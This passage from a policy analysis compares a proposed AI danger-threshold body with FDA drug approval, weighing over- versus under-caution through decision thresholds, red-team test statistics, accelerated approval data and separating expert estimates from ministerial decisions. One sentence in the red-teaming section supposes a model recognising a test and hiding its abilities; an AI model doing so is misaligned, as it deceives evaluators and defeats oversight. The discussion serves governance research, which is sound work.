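A threshold body may also need the developers' goodwill. Platformer reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had said they would give the US government early access to their models, but a company that agrees to testing can later change its mind. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers share much less, for good commercial reasons. Testers who often called models dangerous might get the next model late or not at all. This gives them a clear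 incentive to soften their findings, though there is no public evidence that it has affected one.

Rivalry between countries has the same effect, sometimes for a good reason. Görgen quotes Sacks as saying that Chinese models, among others, would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If that is true, halting an American model prevents at most six months of the harm, which lowers *H* and raises the decision threshold. An official would be right to demand stronger evidence for that reason, but would be biased if they demanded it because the president was worried about China.

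Finally, no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to testify about one. Drug officials remember thalidomide, but even in medicine Congress acted only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Carpenter and Ezell warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. A threshold body might therefore be too relaxed before the first AI disaster and too strict after it.

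### Released, unreleased and never built

Leaver's model of electricity regulators and WHO's slow response to Ebola suggest a rule of thumb: officials avoid the mistakes that other people can detect and publicize. By this rule, whether an AI threshold body would say "dangerous" too often depends on the stage of a model's life.

If officials hold back a model before its release, the developer knows what it has lost, but future customers and other outsiders can't try the model. They may therefore dismiss the developer's complaints as greed, as Friedman expected people to do with drug companies. A large developer can still reach the president, investors and the press, but a startup or a university laboratory probably can't. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that startups and university laboratories are also the least able to survive a delay. So a body might be too lenient with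 the biggest companies and too strict with the rest.

Comparing countries would make some of these delays easier to see. According to a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, European technology rules have already delayed product launches in Europe. Europeans can see which products Americans are already using, much as Wardell could list the medicines available in Britain but not in the United States.

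But when a threshold body recalls a model that people already use, thousands of businesses notice the same morning, and each can describe what has stopped working, as Fable's customers could in June. A mistaken recall is probably the most conspicuous false alarm the body could raise, so we should expect officials to delay recalls even when they have good evidence of danger. An official who foresees this has a good reason to be stricter before release, because a mistaken approval will be harder to correct afterwards.

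If thresholds are too strict, the loss that could grow longest without correction is research that never begins, because people rarely complain about it. For example, a company might drop a plan for a model that could design new vaccines because the model would probably cross a biology threshold. That loss would be as hard to see as the undeveloped drugs in Peltzman's study.

But danger can go unnoticed at this stage too. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an AI model that its developer never released. If both kinds of mistake are invisible, the rule of thumb doesn't predict a bias in either direction.

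### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval would suit advanced AI if it were simply copied. They don't rule out that it could work eventually, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Three of the differences they describe between drugs and AI affect how often a threshold body would be wrong.

**AI models keep changing.** The FDA approves a particular molecule, but an AI model can change after officials have tested it, because its developer trains it further or a customer connects it to new tools. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that developers already update their models almost weekly. Officials will raise false alarms if they apply an old finding to later versions in which the developer has fixed the problem, and they will miss new dangers if they let an old clearance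 stand.

Thresholds also go out of date. Ball explains that a fixed definition of an advanced model covers more companies, including smaller ones, as the technology improves. Yet many definitions written before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, would have missed them even though they were among the most capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the amount of training a model received as a measure that failed in this way. Officials who had no fear of blame and applied such a rule perfectly could still declare the wrong models dangerous.

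**Nobody knows the probabilities.** Doctors have studied drug-related liver damage for decades and know roughly how often it happens and how it ends. There is no such record for epidemics that people start with help from AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite mistakes that can result. Analysts who count only past events leave out every disaster that hasn't happened yet. Analysts who have just read a frightening scenario may greatly exaggerate it, which the paper calls "hyperanxiety".

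Suppose a disaster would cost 1 million and has a true annual chance of 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of 100 a year. Analysts who rely on the record put the expected loss at zero, while frightened analysts who put the chance at 1 in 100 put it at 10,000. If the agreed limit is 1,000, the frightened analysts will stop an AI model that should have gone ahead. In the paper's model, this mistake is more likely early on, when analysts have studied few other scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues take no position on whether today's warnings about AI are exaggerated.

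**The tests are weak.** The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, but they can look only for harms they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, whose designers failed to imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

Kaur (2026) calculated how much officials can learn when a model passes a test, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to 1 test question in 1,000, and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. If a model answers 520 questions without a harmful answer, officials who initially thought it 50% likely to be dangerous should still think it 44% likely. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result should lower their estimate to 7%. Tests of this size are therefore nearly useless for rare harms,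 though they are useful for common ones.

This matters greatly to a body with a low decision threshold. Suppose officials will act on a 1% chance of danger and start out thinking that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. By Kaur's formula, they would need about 3,300 clean answers to get below 1% at rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and about 330,000 at rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. With fewer, they would have to declare the model dangerous even if it had passed every test. The developer would be furious, but the officials would be right given their threshold and the evidence.

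Better tests would change this quickly. Kaur gives the example of a method that draws out harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt with that method drew out no harmful behavior, the officials' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. These percentages are illustrative. A clean result would be weaker evidence of safety if the model could recognize the test and hide its abilities.

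Some dangers are easier to test for than others. Just Security argues that hacking is a good subject for a threshold because a model either exploits a software weakness or it doesn't. Such a test shows what the model can do. But the dispute over Fable, which also concerned hacking, was largely about how much the model added to what attackers could already get elsewhere, and that is harder to test.

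### When caution is justified

An AI threshold body should perhaps act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator needs, partly because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. With the earlier values of *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, the decision threshold is 4.8%. If officials could prevent four-fifths of the harm from a bad drug by withdrawing it promptly, *H* would fall to 20 and the threshold would rise to 20%. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back, so the threshold would stay at 4.8%. Carpenter and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society should adopt a new technology more slowly when a disaster would do more damage.

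Consent is another reason. A patient accepts the risk of a drug in the hope of getting better, but someone who catches an engineered virus may never have used AI. If a legislature counted harm to such people double, the threshold would fall to 5/205, or 2.4%.

Officials who gave the lost benefit only half its weight because they feared blame would arrive at the same 2.4%. As with drug regulators, nobody could tell from the findings alone whether officials were acting from fear or from principle.

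Bostrom argued in 2026 that both reasons also count against delay, since people who die waiting for a cure didn't choose the delay and their deaths can't be undone either. The weight of this argument depends on how likely the model is to have saved them. That likelihood is low for a model that mostly writes software, but it could be high for one that is about to produce a cancer drug.

### Safeguards or a halt

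The harm from a false finding also depends on the response to it. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model unchanged would cause 1,000 units of harm. Extra safeguards would prevent 800 of those units, but if the model was harmless, they would cause 2 units of harm by blocking some honest questions. A halt would prevent all 1,000 units but would cause 100 if the model was harmless. Officials think there is a 3% chance that the model is dangerous.

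| Response | Loss if dangerous | Loss if harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 30 |
| Extra safeguards | 200 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Halt | 0 | 100 | 97 |

Officials should declare the model dangerous if that finding would lead to safeguards, but let the model through if it would lead to a halt. Compared with doing nothing, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.25%, and a halt only when it is above 9.1%. If officials can choose between the two, a halt is better only above about 33%.

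If officials called 100 such models "dangerous", about 97 of those findings would be false. With safeguards as the response, the false findings would cause losses of 194 in total, and the three correct ones would prevent losses of 2,400. With a halt, the false findings would cause losses of 9,700, and the correct ones would prevent losses of 3,000. Always saying "dangerous" would therefore be sound policy if the response were safeguards, but severe over-triggering if it were a halt.

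The response to a finding also affects how officials behave. A halt antagonizes a powerful developer, so officials whose findings automatically trigger one may wait too long, as WHO did when an Ebola declaration risked prompting travel bans. A filter that blocks a few questions annoys many people slightly, but hardly any of them will complain to a politician. We should therefore expect more false findings of danger when the response is mild. Each would do little damage, but the total could become large if nobody removed old filters.

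A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would separate judging whether an AI model is too dangerous from deciding whether to block it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If they found one too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The verifiers could then report a 3% chance of disaster without blocking the model themselves, although the developer would still dislike the publicity.

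### What would tip the balance

| | Over-triggering likelier | Under-triggering likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Required certainty | Officials choose it, with only safety in mind | Officials must prove danger with tests that miss rare harms |
| While officials deliberate | The model waits | The model stays on sale |
| Access to models | The law guarantees it | Developers can withdraw it |
| Response to a finding | Mild, with costs spread over many users | An automatic halt of a popular product |
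| Developers affected | Small, or not yet started | Large, with political allies |
| Recent history | An AI disaster | None |

A voluntary body set up today would mostly have the features in the right-hand column. It would depend on a few rich companies for access, operate under a president worried about China, and have no disaster to point to. Despite Friedman's argument, it would probably say "dangerous" too rarely about the models that matter most.

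Independence, in the form of secure funding, a legal right to test models and protection from dismissal, would free officials from much of the pressure to stay quiet, but not from blame for a catastrophe. If the law also made every model wait for clearance and let officials decide how sure they had to be, the body would look much more like the FDA. Over-triggering would then become the more likely mistake, especially after a first disaster.

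## Which rules could correct over-caution, and what do they cost?

Reformers have proposed many rules to prevent over-caution in drug regulation, and an AI threshold body could adopt versions of them. But most of these rules make it easier to approve harmful products as well as good ones. With *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, a rule that prevents 100 restrictive errors avoids a loss of 500, so it is worth having only if it adds fewer than five permissive errors. These rules would do harm if the body were already too lenient, as a voluntary AI body set up today probably would be.

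### A duty to count benefits

The law could require officials to weigh what people lose when a product stays off the market. Officials who approved a risky product would then have some protection from blame if something went wrong, because they could cite the law. This requirement would matter most where the law had left *B* out altogether, as it had for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before its new mission.

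Deciding which benefits count is harder. The FDA already weighs a drug's benefit to the patients who would take it, but in two disputed approvals its officials also brought up the benefit to future research. *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, by Sachs, Price and Zettler, describes the argument over the Duchenne drug eteplirsen. Janet Woodcock noted that without approval the manufacturer could not afford to keep studying it and similar drugs. Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist, thought that approving eteplirsen on such weak evidence could discourage other companies from developing drugs that worked. The same disagreement followed Aduhelm. Sachs and colleagues conclude that the FDA should not weigh innovation separately when it judges safety and effectiveness, and complain that it has no transparent strategy for weighing it.

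A vague duty to weigh benefits would let officials justify almost any decision. A safer law would name the benefits that count and have someone other than the applicant estimate them. For AI, the duty belongs with whoever decides how to respond when a model crosses a threshold, because a model's usefulness does not affect whether it can help someone make a weapon.

### Deadlines and silence

A deadline lets outsiders see that a decision is late, so officials have a reason to fear being slow. The review deadlines that the US introduced in 1992, together with extra staff, brought drugs to patients months sooner but probably reduced safety somewhat. Deadlines also need lasting support. Kuntz reports that the council of political appointees that had hurried the FDA's one- and two-month reviews is no longer active.

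A stronger rule treats an application as approved if officials don't act on it by a deadline, as American drug law did from 1938 to 1962. Officials who are afraid to decide can then no longer avoid a decision just by waiting. But they can still ask for more data each time the deadline approaches. Frances Kelsey did this with thalidomide, and a timid official could do the same with a good drug.

Default approval is also most dangerous in hard cases. If an application still open at the deadline has an 8% chance of being harmful, approving it loses 8 on average, while refusing it loses 4.6.

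AI models go out of date so quickly that an approval body would have to judge each one within weeks. If it missed that deadline, the developer could release the model with extra safeguards until the body decided. This would harm users less than an indefinite wait and would be safer than an unconditional release.

### Approve now, confirm later

Since 1992 the FDA has offered *accelerated approval* for drugs against serious diseases with few treatments. A company only has to show that its drug improves an indirect measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Provisional approval should worry officials less than final approval, because everyone knows from the start that some of these drugs will fail.

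FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals as of June 2025. Each approval is for one use of a drug, so a single drug can have several. Three studies count how many accelerated approvals the agency later confirmed. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum) covers nearly all types of drug, while *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cover cancer drugs.

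| | Approvals covered | Confirmed | Still waiting | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum | Most drugs, 1992–2025 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 20% | 18% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 cancer uses, 2012–2020 | 57% | 26% | 18% |

The research and advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research found a slightly lower share, with 189 of 344 approvals confirmed, or 54%.

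Confirmation doesn't always mean that patients live longer. Of the 102 confirmed cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, only 34 had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Some of the others may have improved patients' quality of life, but only 35 of the trials reported on that, and 14 of those found an improvement.

Confirmation is also slow. Cancer drugs took a median of 3.1 years to be confirmed and 3.8 years to be withdrawn. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a 2022 government investigation that found 35 of 104 unfinished confirmations behind schedule. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadline.

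Congress changed the rules in December 2022, after the Aduhelm dispute. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way by the time it grants approval, and companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The agency also has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Only three companies have contested a withdrawal. The two cases before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one after took seven.

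Starting the trial early should help. Cancer drugs whose trials were already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to confirm, compared with 5.6 for the rest. But the early start may explain only part of that difference, because companies may start sooner on drugs they have more faith in, and Tibau and colleagues found that the most beneficial drugs were also the quickest to pass.

*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) reports that the median time to confirm a cancer drug fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Most of the later period came before the reform, and some of the improvement may not be real, because the median leaves out drugs still awaiting confirmation. A drug approved in 2022, for example, is counted only if it was confirmed quickly. Ronnebaum puts the expected wait for drugs approved since 2021 at about four years.

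The new rule is hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects the heart. Fewer than 150 Americans have it. The company had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, but now it has to start the trial before the drug is approved.

Naci and colleagues come closest to estimating the total loss. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance program for people over 65, got cancer drugs early through accelerated approval. By the end of 2022 they had gained about 76,000 years of life compared with waiting for confirmation, or about five months each. Three uses accounted for 68% of that gain, and 17% of the patients had taken a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

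Accelerated approval therefore seems to have saved more life than it took among these patients, at a high price. The estimate leaves out nonfatal side effects that made patients miserable. It also assumes that companies would not have finished their trials any sooner if they had been unable to sell the drugs in the meantime.

An AI body could copy the arrangement by letting a developer release a model to a limited group first, and to everyone only after outside testers have spent a few months trying to defeat its safeguards. This works only if the developer can withdraw the model, so its weights can't be published. Officials must also be willing to order a withdrawal. The drug eteplirsen was still on sale in 2026, even though its maker had missed the deadline for confirming that it works.

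### Relying on another country's approval

A regulator can accept a foreign approval instead of repeating the review, or use it to shorten its own. Its officials then share responsibility with the foreign regulators if something goes wrong. Since 2024 Britain has offered quicker decisions on drugs that certain other regulators, including the FDA, have approved, though it can still refuse them.

How much recognition helps depends on why a drug is late. Most of Canada's delay seems to arise because companies apply there later, so recognition would help mainly by making it cheap to apply. The FDA has less to gain because it usually decides first. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, the program the FDA announced in November 2026 is meant to help companies sell their products in other countries, not to speed up approval in the US.

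Automatic recognition would have let thalidomide into the United States, since it was already on sale in Europe when Merrell applied. Suppose two regulators each approve 10% of harmful drugs and refuse 20% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If approval by either is enough, the combined system approves 19% of harmful drugs but refuses only 4% of good ones. With the usual stakes, the average loss per application falls from 1.45 with one regulator to 1.14 with two if 5% of drugs are harmful, but rises from 1.90 to 2.08 if 10% are.

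Once one country has cleared an AI model, another country's refusal may prevent little harm. Engineered viruses and cyberattacks cross borders, so releasing a model in one country exposes people everywhere. The country that refuses it would lose most of the benefits and still face much of the danger. This is an argument for recognizing foreign clearances, but it also means that the most lenient body sets the level of risk for everyone.

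### Publishing the refusals

When the FDA has refused a drug, the public has usually had to rely on the company's explanation, because the agency treated its complete response letters as confidential. FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusal, and the releases mentioned 93 of them, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by someone who campaigns for the letters to be published. The FDA proposed publishing them in 2010 but didn't go through with it. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, said the obstacle in his time was the staff required to black out trade secrets.

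In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 for drugs that companies had abandoned, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected*). But it paused publication in April 2026, after a law firm objected on behalf of an unnamed drug company, Fierce Biotech (2026) reported. The agency published 14 more letters in July, and has proposed a rule and asked Congress for clearer authority (Fierce Biotech, 2026). *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the releases seemed to have stopped again by 12 November.

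Publishing refusal letters is meant to make refusals as visible as approvals. But a letter lists a drug's faults and doesn't estimate how many patients will suffer without it, so many letters will make the agency look better. Publication is still useful because readers can see whether officials had good reasons to refuse, which protects those who did. It is too early to know whether publication has changed any decisions.

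The European Medicines Agency usually publishes an account of its refusals. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal for the FDA to do something similar, with a deadline for publication and a neutral summary whenever redactions would make the letter unreadable.

An AI body would have to keep more information secret, because an explanation of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help attackers. It might have to withhold the details until the developer had fixed the problem. It could still immediately disclose which threshold the model had crossed and how sure the experts were. The public learned less than that when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

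### Counting both kinds of error afterwards

Published reasons don't show whether a refusal was right. For each refused or delayed drug, auditors could check how patients did in countries where it was on sale and estimate the lives lost to the refusal or delay. They would also estimate the lives lost to harmful drugs that the agency approved. A credible estimate of deaths from delay might bring the agency blame, as David Graham's estimate of the harm from Vioxx did.

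Such estimates are easy to slant, as the beta-blocker totals show. Auditors should therefore choose their method before they see the results, and subtract the harm that refusals prevented. Even then, their estimates can't account for drugs that no company developed.

Restrictions on part of an AI model are easier to audit. Reviewers can sample the questions a filter blocked and check how many were legitimate. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter about two months after launch, much faster than anyone corrects a mistaken refusal to approve a drug.

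Findings about whole models are much harder to check because there are so few models. Suppose a body gives each of 100 models a 3% chance of being dangerous. If its estimates are good, about three should be dangerous, but any number from zero to seven would be unsurprising. At ten models a year, auditors would need a decade to collect these results, and even then they could hardly tell a true rate of 3% from one of 1% or 5%. They would also have to judge the quality of the tests and the reasoning.

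### A second panel

A company could also appeal to a second panel, so that one timid official couldn't block a good product. The arithmetic is similar to that for foreign recognition, but the second panel reads the same file, so it is more likely than a foreign regulator to repeat the first panel's mistakes.

The FDA's committees of outside advisers offer a second opinion before the agency decides. Annie Kennedy complained to the Senate about how few of them met in 2025, and said the agency had cancelled some meetings about rare-disease drugs that it later rejected.

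The weakness of appeals is that companies challenge refusals, while the people an approval will harm don't yet know who they are. A panel that hears only from companies can overturn refusals, rightly or wrongly, but never approvals. Appeals can also be allowed against approvals, as when FDA reviewers unsuccessfully challenged the approval of eteplirsen. An AI body could give outside testers the right to challenge a clearance.

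Somebody also has to decide what happens during an appeal. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on sale for 30 months while its maker fought the withdrawal. A developer contesting a halt should get an answer within weeks, and the safeguards should stay on until then.

### Experts estimate, someone else decides

If a finding of danger automatically halts a model, the experts who make the finding are also deciding how much risk is worth taking. Experts on viruses may know very little about what the model's users would lose. The two jobs can be separated if the experts report a probability, such as a 3% chance that the model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. A minister, or another official who answers to the public, then chooses whether to do nothing, require safeguards or order a halt.

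This relieves some of the pressure on the experts. If a disaster happens, an expert who called the model safe was plainly wrong, but one who put the risk at 3% may have been right, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. The developer also has less reason to attack experts who can't block its product. After the Aduhelm approval, the public was angry at the FDA's leaders, not at the advisers who had told them the evidence was too weak.

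The experts may still be tempted to adjust their estimates to get the decision they want. If everyone knows that the minister halts any model whose estimated risk is above 9%, an expert who dreads a disaster can say 10%. Scoring estimates against what happens would discourage this. A common method counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the outcome and the estimate, so a lower score is better. Someone who believes the chance is 3% can expect a score of about 0.029 for saying 3% and 0.034 for saying 10%.

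Nobody can score a prediction about a model that the government has halted. The body could instead score its experts on questions that can be answered soon, such as whether outside testers will defeat a model's safeguards within three months.

Experts can be blamed even when they only advise. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. Publishing a probability instead of reassuring people might have protected them better.

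It also matters who can ask the experts for an opinion. The World Health Organization already separates advice from decisions, but its director-general chooses when to call the emergency committee, which first met on Ebola in August 2014. The EU's scientific panel on AI can send an alert without being asked.

Separation can move the blame problem to the minister. If the minister allows a model despite a 3% risk estimate and an attack follows, newspapers will report the warning, whereas no comparable document will show what people lost if the minister halts the model.

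In the earlier example, a dangerous model causes 200 units of harm with safeguards and none if halted, while a harmless one causes losses of 2 with safeguards and 100 if halted. A minister who gives all these losses full weight should prefer a halt to safeguards only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 33%. One who feels only a fifth of the losses from restricting a harmless model would order a halt above about 9%. At a probability of 15%, that minister would order a halt with an expected loss of 85, compared with about 32 for safeguards. Pressure from developers can raise the threshold instead. A minister who feels only a fifth of the harm from a dangerous model would not order a halt until the probability reached about 71%.

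Politicians may also avoid the decision. In the European Union, a scientific agency assesses pesticides and national governments vote on whether to allow them. In 2023 the agency reported no critical concerns about the weedkiller glyphosate, but the governments couldn't reach the required majority for or against it. The decision passed to the European Commission, which renewed the approval.

One partial remedy is to have a different group of experts estimate the losses from a halt, and to publish both estimates on the same day. Ignoring either could then embarrass the minister. Another is for the legislature to fix the response to each range of probabilities in advance. But an expert who reports a probability high enough to trigger a halt, such as 34%, is in effect ordering one, so the pressure returns to the experts. A reasonable compromise would let ministers depart from the fixed response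 only if they publish their reasons.

### Milder responses and findings that expire

A minister who can choose safeguards short of a halt can act before the evidence justifies a halt. The WHO's Ebola reviewers wanted an intermediate alert for much the same reason. In 2024, however, the WHO's members added a new alert level above the existing emergency, which didn't make an early warning any easier to issue.

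To stop mild restrictions from piling up, a finding could expire after, say, six months unless the body renewed it on fresh evidence. Omission bias would then favor ending restrictions, because they would lapse if officials did nothing.

Letting findings expire suits AI because rival models catch up quickly. With the usual stakes of 100 and 5, the decision threshold is 4.8%. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere six months later, releasing the model might add only 5 units of harm instead of 100, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A finding that was right in January could therefore be over-cautious by July, even if the model hadn't changed.

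Officials who fear blame might renew every finding without reviewing it, so renewal should require new tests. Overworked officials might let a sound finding lapse by accident, and the developer could publish the model's weights the next day. If a release can't be undone, the expiry of a halt should allow only a limited release with safeguards, and publishing the weights should still require an explicit decision.
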